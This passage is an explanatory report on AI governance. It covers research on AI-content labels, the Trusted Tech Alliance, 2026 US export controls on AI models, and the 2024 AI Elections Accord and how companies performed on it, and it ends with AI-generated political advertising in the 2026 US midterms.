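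Labels had some of the effect Plattner would want. When a false claim came with an AI image, participants correctly rejected it 84.9 percent of the time if the image had a label and 82.1 percent if it didn't. But the two groups that saw labels were worse than the control group at spotting false claims illustrated with human-made images (z = −3.15, p = .002). They were also more likely to reject true claims that came with AI images. On a standard measure of how well people tell true from false, where zero means guessing, the control group scored 0.47 and the groups with labels scored 0.41.

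Walker was right about the direction, at least for images, but "automatically" is much too strong. The loss in overall judgement was very small, and participants in every group leaned towards disbelief. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite an earlier study of news headlines that found no such spillover. The finding may therefore depend on the use of images, or on how many labelled and unlabelled posts people see side by side.

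In other experiments, labels affected how people responded to the labelled content, though not always. *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels reduced belief in the claims implied by AI images by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested a news article on 3,861 British adults. A label lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale without making people more worried about misinformation in general. Each participant read only one article, so the study didn't test how a label affects judgments of an unlabelled article next to it. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that AI-written messages about public policy moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and that telling readers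 an AI had written them made no significant difference.

None of this is a good reason to reject all of Plattner's proposals, because Walker's objection doesn't apply to the signatures. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend exploring ways to certify authentic content, alongside labels. Signatures have a practical weakness, since a screenshot removes the provenance data that many platforms rely on. They might also lead readers to distrust genuine photographs from people who had never signed anything. Nobody in the Munich discussion is reported to have raised that possibility, though Walker's demand for testing in advance would apply equally to it.

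### The Trusted Tech Alliance

Asked about global standards in 2025, Walker praised the work of bodies such as the OECD and the UN but said each country's rules would end up reflecting its own "cultural values". In 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, presented the Trusted Tech Alliance, in which companies are trying to agree on cross-border standards themselves. Like the AI Elections Accord of 2024, the alliance is a voluntary commitment.

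The launch release from the Trusted Tech Alliance (2026) lists 15 companies from 10 countries. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, brought the total to 16 companies and 11 countries. The other members are:

- AI developers and cloud providers: Anthropic, Cohere, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Nscale
- networks and telecommunications: Cassava Technologies, Ericsson, Jio Platforms, Nokia and NTT
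- chips, business software and defence: Rapidus, SAP, Hanwha and Saab

OpenAI, Meta and Palantir are not on the list, and neither is any Chinese company.

Members accept five principles: transparent governance and ethical conduct; secure development with operational transparency and independent assessment; oversight of their supply chains; an open and resilient digital ecosystem; and respect for the rule of law and data protection. The most concrete obligation is that members must bind their suppliers by contract to security and quality standards. Smith said the principles were "clear" and "verifiable" and applied regardless of a provider's nationality.

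Independent assessment could set the Alliance apart from an ordinary statement of good intentions. The launch release doesn't specify who would carry it out, against which standard, how often, or what would happen to a member that failed. Techzine's *Trusted Tech Alliance establishes five principles for secure technology* called the principles general and open to interpretation, and noted that openness means something different to a cloud company than to a maker of chip machines. An assessor would have to define such terms before checking whether members comply.

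The Alliance does not appear to have published any assessment, detailed standard or joint position since February 2026, though members may be working on them in private. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy (2026), based at Purdue University in the US, launched a separate project with a similar name, the Global Trusted Tech Standard, in November.

A harder objection is that companies can't guarantee commitments their governments may forbid them to keep. heise's *Trusted Tech Alliance* noted that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic are all subject to the US Cloud Act, which gives American authorities far-reaching access to data wherever the companies store it. It raised the suspicion of "sovereignty washing", or selling dependence on a foreign supplier as independence. The Alliance's principles don't remove the problem, because a member that handed over a European customer's data under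 a valid American order could say it was respecting the rule of law.

### Digital sovereignty after June 2026

Europeans had a more direct reason to worry four months after the launch, when the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic, a founding member of the Alliance, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

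The order weakens two of the arguments that executives made in Munich. Gallagher had presented regulation as Europe's handicap, but Washington took leading American models off the market before the Commission's power to restrict them had begun. Smith had argued for judging suppliers by their commitments, whatever their nationality, but Anthropic's customers would have lost access for 19 days even if the company had met all five principles.

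Demand for digital sovereignty, a state's ability to run its essential technology without depending on foreign companies or governments, was already growing. According to GZERO Media, SAP's Wolfgang Dierker said on the 2026 Global Stage panel that customers increasingly wanted sovereign cloud and AI services, but that definitions of sovereignty still varied. Nine days before the Anthropic order, the European Commission proposed new laws on chips and on cloud and AI. Its announcement, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), reported President Ursula von der Leyen as saying that Europe could not risk depending on others for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids. The plan would not shut out American suppliers. DIGITALEUROPE welcomed it for keeping the market open to companies from allied countries and letting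 member states decide how much risk to accept for each use.

Germany's armed forces have been less welcoming to Palantir. A senior military official told the newspaper Handelsblatt that they did not intend to give the company contracts, and the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he wanted a European alternative in the long term. Harici's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp criticizes Germany over reluctance to award military contracts* reports these remarks and Karp's response in an interview with Bild, another German newspaper. Karp said he did not understand how Germany thought it could afford this, and asked whether Europe would defend itself with products "tested in PowerPoint".

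He also addressed sovereignty, using Ukraine as his example. The Ukrainians write and control almost all the code for their air defence and targeting operations, he said, and Palantir can neither see what they are doing nor stop them. If that is accurate, the company could not spy on such a customer or interfere in its operations. But the customer might still be unable to keep the system running for long without Palantir's updates and engineers if Washington ordered the company to withdraw them.

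## The 2024 AI Elections Accord and what came of it

On 16 February 2024, 20 technology companies announced the Accord at the MSC. It was a voluntary commitment to act against election deepfakes, AI-generated recordings and images in which real people appear to say or do things they never did. More than four billion people in over 40 countries were due to vote that year. The Accord had numbered promises and an end date, so outsiders could try to check what the companies had done, which is harder with an executive's remarks on a panel.

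### What the companies promised

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) defines "Deceptive AI Election Content" as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that either deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures in an election, or give voters false information about when, where or how they can lawfully vote.

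The definition leaves out written text, so the Accord did not apply if a chatbot typed the wrong date for a primary. Chatbots were already known to make such errors. CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024) cited a January 2024 study by the non-profit AI Democracy Projects, in which models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral regularly gave wrong answers to questions about voting. The signatories also excluded research models and products meant mainly for businesses. They acknowledged that "cheapfakes", which people make without AI, could be used for the same purposes as deepfakes.

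The Accord had seven goals: prevention, provenance (showing where content came from), detection, "responsive protection" (swift and proportionate responses to incidents), evaluation, public awareness and resilience. To pursue them, the companies committed to eight steps "through 2024":

1. developing technology to reduce the risk, including "working toward" machine-readable marks on realistic AI content
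2. assessing their own models for the risk
3. "seeking to detect" deceptive content on their online platforms
4. "seeking to appropriately address" what they detect there
5. sharing best practices and "exploring pathways to share" tools and warning signals
6. telling the public how they deal with such content
7. continuing to engage with civil society groups and academics
8. supporting efforts to make the public more aware and resilient

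The promises are loosely worded. A company keeps the third one if it seeks to detect deepfakes, even if it finds none of those on its platform. The commitment to "working toward" a mark on AI content has no deadline. Each company can decide whether dealing "appropriately" with a fake means deleting it, labeling it or leaving it alone. Platforms also promised to safeguard satire and political expression, which is sensible but gives them a reason to cite for leaving a fake online.

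The accord's goals went further than its commitments. The fifth goal was to evaluate jointly how the companies had dealt with deceptive content, but no commitment clearly corresponds to it. Prevention was the first goal, yet no commitment required a company to make its models refuse to imitate a candidate.

### Provenance data and watermarks

The first commitment names two technologies. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains an open standard for provenance metadata, a signed record attached to a file. Software that creates or edits a picture can note in the record when and how it did so, and whether it used AI. Adobe compared this record to a "nutrition label" in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024). LinkedIn displays a small "Cr" icon on images with this metadata, which users can click to see the image's history.

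A watermark is part of the content itself. Software changes the pixels or the sound in ways people are unlikely to notice, and a matching detector looks for those changes. Google's SynthID works this way. By September 2024, Google had extended it to text, audio, images and video.

A watermark can survive a screenshot that strips out metadata, but CyberScoop reported that experts considered watermarking immature and easy to bypass. Either kind of mark is good evidence that a file came from a particular AI tool, but a file without one isn't necessarily genuine, because many tools don't add them. The signatories conceded that no combination of these techniques could "fully mitigate" the risk.

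### Who signed, and what they said

Executives from Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok gathered in Munich to announce the accord, and 12 other companies also signed it, according to the Associated Press report by O'Brien and Swenson (2024), *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*. The 12 included Anthropic, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and Stability AI, which makes an image generator. X's signing was a surprise because Elon Musk had sharply cut its moderation teams. Midjourney, which makes another popular image generator, did not sign and did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr joined later, bringing the total on the Munich Security Conference's list to 27.

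In the launch announcement from the Munich Security Conference (2024), Microsoft's Brad Smith said that AI had not created election deception, but the companies had to ensure it "doesn't help deception flourish". Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, promised to enforce policies against abuse and to be more transparent about AI-generated content. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, hoped the Accord would be a "meaningful step". Google's Kent Walker was the most open about the industry's interest, saying that digital abuse must not threaten AI's "generational opportunity" to improve economies and create jobs.

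Clegg told the Associated Press before the conference that each company "quite rightly" had its own content policies and that the Accord was not an attempt "to impose a straitjacket on everybody". Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, supported the voluntary action at the launch but said the Commission would "insist on full compliance with all the laws".

### The fake Biden call

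In January 2024, the month before the accord's launch, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice tried to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. The calls clearly fit the accord's definition because they used convincing AI-generated audio to deceptively fake a candidate's voice.

But the commitments to detect and address such content cover only the signatories' "online distribution platforms", and no telephone company signed. If someone had posted a recording of the call on Facebook, Meta's commitments would have applied to the recording but would not have helped the people who had already answered the call.

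The maker of the voice-cloning software had a better chance to intervene. Blocking the clone would have worked, but marking the audio would have helped little, since phone calls do not carry metadata and a person answering one has no watermark detector. ElevenLabs went further than the Accord required. It reported in September 2024 that it was expanding tools to stop users from cloning the voices of major candidates, and that it could trace audio to the account that made it.

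US law was more useful in this case. Shortly before the Accord's launch, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices in robocalls are illegal. O'Brien and Swenson pointed out that the ruling doesn't cover audio deepfakes on social media or in campaign advertisements. The Accord did apply to social media, so each measure partly filled the gaps in the other.

### Was a voluntary pledge good enough?

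The Brussels think tank Bruegel made the best case for the Accord in *Tech firms' promise to fight election fakes is a good start* (2024). It accepted that the commitments were vague and unenforceable but thought this was beside the point. Nobody knew of a complete solution, and there was no time to impose one before the elections. The signatories included nearly all the companies that mattered for making or spreading deepfakes, and competitors had agreed to cooperate. A shared definition helps them do so, because platforms can't usefully exchange warnings about a type of content until they agree on what it includes. However, Midjourney did not sign, which left a real gap in the Accord's coverage.

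Critics objected that the companies had not committed to ban or remove deepfakes. The Brennan Center (2024), a policy institute at New York University, called the pledges "entirely unenforceable". It still credited the companies with a commitment to remove deceptive content when needed, though the Accord's text does not go that far. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) criticized the Accord for lacking concrete benchmarks and contrasted it with the Santa Clara Principles, a set of transparency practices for social media companies that includes reporting enforcement figures and the accuracy rates of automated decisions.

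Bruegel's argument about time explains why there was no binding law in 2024, but it is a much weaker excuse for the lack of benchmarks. The 20 companies were able to agree on a definition, so they could also have agreed on a few numbers to report. By May, Senator Mark Warner, chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, was telling the companies to "show us the beef". Microsoft's Dave Leichtman was confident that the companies would meet their commitments and hoped the Brennan Center would agree after the election.

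### The Brennan Center's verdict

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), published a year after the launch, drew on three sources: replies to a letter Warner sent in May 2024, updates on the Accord's website from that September, and replies to the Center's own request in December. About 85 percent of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half took either of the other opportunities to report.

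For each source, the researchers rated every company on every commitment as met, partly met, or not met (which included giving no information). They marked a commitment "not applicable" if it made no sense for a company's products, such as content policies for the chip designer Arm. They then kept each company's best rating on each commitment from the three sources. The best ratings in the Brennan Center's spreadsheet add up to the following totals for the 27 companies.

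| Commitment | Met | Partly met | Not met or no information | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop technology | 11 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 2. Assess models | 6 | 4 | 11 | 6 |
| 3. Detect content | 12 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 4. Address content | 11 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 5. Cooperate across the industry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 6. Inform the public about policies | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| 7. Engage with civil society | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
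| 8. Raise public awareness | 10 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| **Total** | **75** | **59** | **62** | **20** |

By their own account, companies fully met 38 percent of the commitments that applied to them. Only Google and OpenAI met all eight. Meta and TikTok met six and partly met the other two. Microsoft also met six, but it did not describe assessing its own models for the risk in any of its three replies. X met one, and NetApp and Zefr received the lowest rating on every commitment.

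A low rating is weak evidence that a company did nothing. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings across the three sources arose because the company had submitted no report. Warner's office never contacted Zefr. Not reporting was still a failure, because the companies had promised transparency, which Bruegel had said even the least prepared signatory could manage.

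The high ratings are not well supported either. The researchers accepted the companies' statements as true without checking them independently. Amazon's top rating for assessing its models was based on an email from Schrantz (2025) that described tests for chemical, biological, nuclear and other risks but did not mention elections. The reply may have been general because the Brennan Center's message also asked about a separate White House pledge, but it is still weak evidence for a rating of "met". LG AI Research reported a chatbot for its group's employees as progress, although the Accord excluded such products.

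Even the more specific numbers are hard to interpret. TikTok said that of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity rules in the third quarter of 2024, it found over 97 percent before any user reported them. That figure covers more than AI content and excludes videos that TikTok missed. For future agreements, the Brennan Center recommended that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits.

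### Did deepfakes affect the 2024 elections?

The damage deepfakes did is a separate question from whether companies kept their promises, because a company could break its promises in a year with few effective fakes, or keep them and still miss a fake that did harm. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the outcome of a major election. Just Security judged the effect smaller than some had feared. Warner (2026) wrote that the Biden calls and a Russian attempt to smear a vice-presidential candidate had "largely failed" to affect the US elections meaningfully.

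None of these judgements includes an estimate of how many votes deepfakes changed. An estimate would require comparing people who saw a particular fake with similar people who did not, and separating its effect from everything else they heard during the campaign. The absence of direct evidence therefore counts more strongly against a large, obvious effect than against a small one in a close race.

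Romania's constitutional court annulled the presidential election in response to evidence of Russian interference and cited the extensive use of AI, according to Just Security. The ruling didn't establish how many Romanians had voted differently because of AI content.

This evidence gives little reason to credit the Accord for the quiet year. The best video generators were not yet widely available. OpenAI was restricting Sora to testers, and in May 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not expect to release it before an election that year. Google planned to offer its own generator, Veo, only to selected creators. Withholding these products may have prevented more fakes than watermarks did, but that protection lasts only until the companies release them.

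### After the Accord expired

The Accord appears to have no successor. At the 2025 conference, the MSC and the Democracy and Culture Foundation held a roundtable for 25 people from technology companies, politics, academia and civil society to discuss the Accord's future. In June 2026, 24 organisations asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the same measures for future elections, in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), which suggests that the companies had not renewed the pledge. They also complained that several platforms had scaled back their election programmes. The Trusted Tech Alliance does not replace the Accord, because its principles include no commitments on elections.

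Companies made separate plans for the 2026 US midterm elections. Bernard (2026) compared them in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. OpenAI and Google were using watermarks and C2PA metadata, and OpenAI had decided not to accept political ads. Anthropic, whose models don't generate images, video or audio, concentrated on reliable voting information, political bias and tests for misuse. Meta planned to label AI content in ads and posts but gave no information about safeguards on its own AI models. Microsoft did not appear to have updated its 2024 commitments, and xAI had no clear election policy. CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* noted that parts of OpenAI's plan repackaged earlier announcements.

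The most useful thing about the Accord was its common list of promises, which let anyone compare the companies. Separate plans can be as strict as a joint one, or stricter, but they lack such a list.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The Accord was concerned with people who secretly make and spread fakes. By 2025, candidates were using the technology under their own names. In Virginia, John Reid, the Republican candidate for lieutenant governor, debated an AI-generated version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, after she declined to face him. In New York, Andrew Cuomo posted a deepfake ad about an opponent and soon deleted it, according to Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025).

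A year later, political advertisers were spending heavily on AI-made ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by early September. Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reported 220 ads and $137 million in spending by mid-October. After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million, with about 90 percent of the ads from Republican-affiliated groups.

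Deck put this at more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 cycle. The multiple is so large mainly because 2024 spending was tiny. It implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 on such ads that year. The total also covers very different uses of AI, from replacing stock footage, which deceives nobody about a candidate, to showing a Texas Senate candidate delivering a fabricated monologue. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), reported that Republicans had used AI to show opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton.

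The monologue might well have met the Accord's definition if viewers could mistake it for real. Even in 2024, the companies would have had wide discretion to leave it up, since they had promised to protect political expression. The commitments on detection and response would not have applied to a television broadcast.

*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. Google and Meta had reported in 2024 that they required election advertisers to disclose realistic AI content. Their rules may have worked better than this figure implies, because it is based on disclaimers in the videos themselves and could miss labels that a platform placed beside an ad.

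Enforceable law, the Brennan Center's preferred remedy, did not solve the problem either, at least in the form the United States had. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, reported that state laws had not ended the lack of disclosure. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, blamed the patchwork of those laws for the many ads that disclosed nothing. That is as much an argument for a national rule as against regulation, but Congress had not passed the comprehensive law that Warner was still calling for in March 2026.
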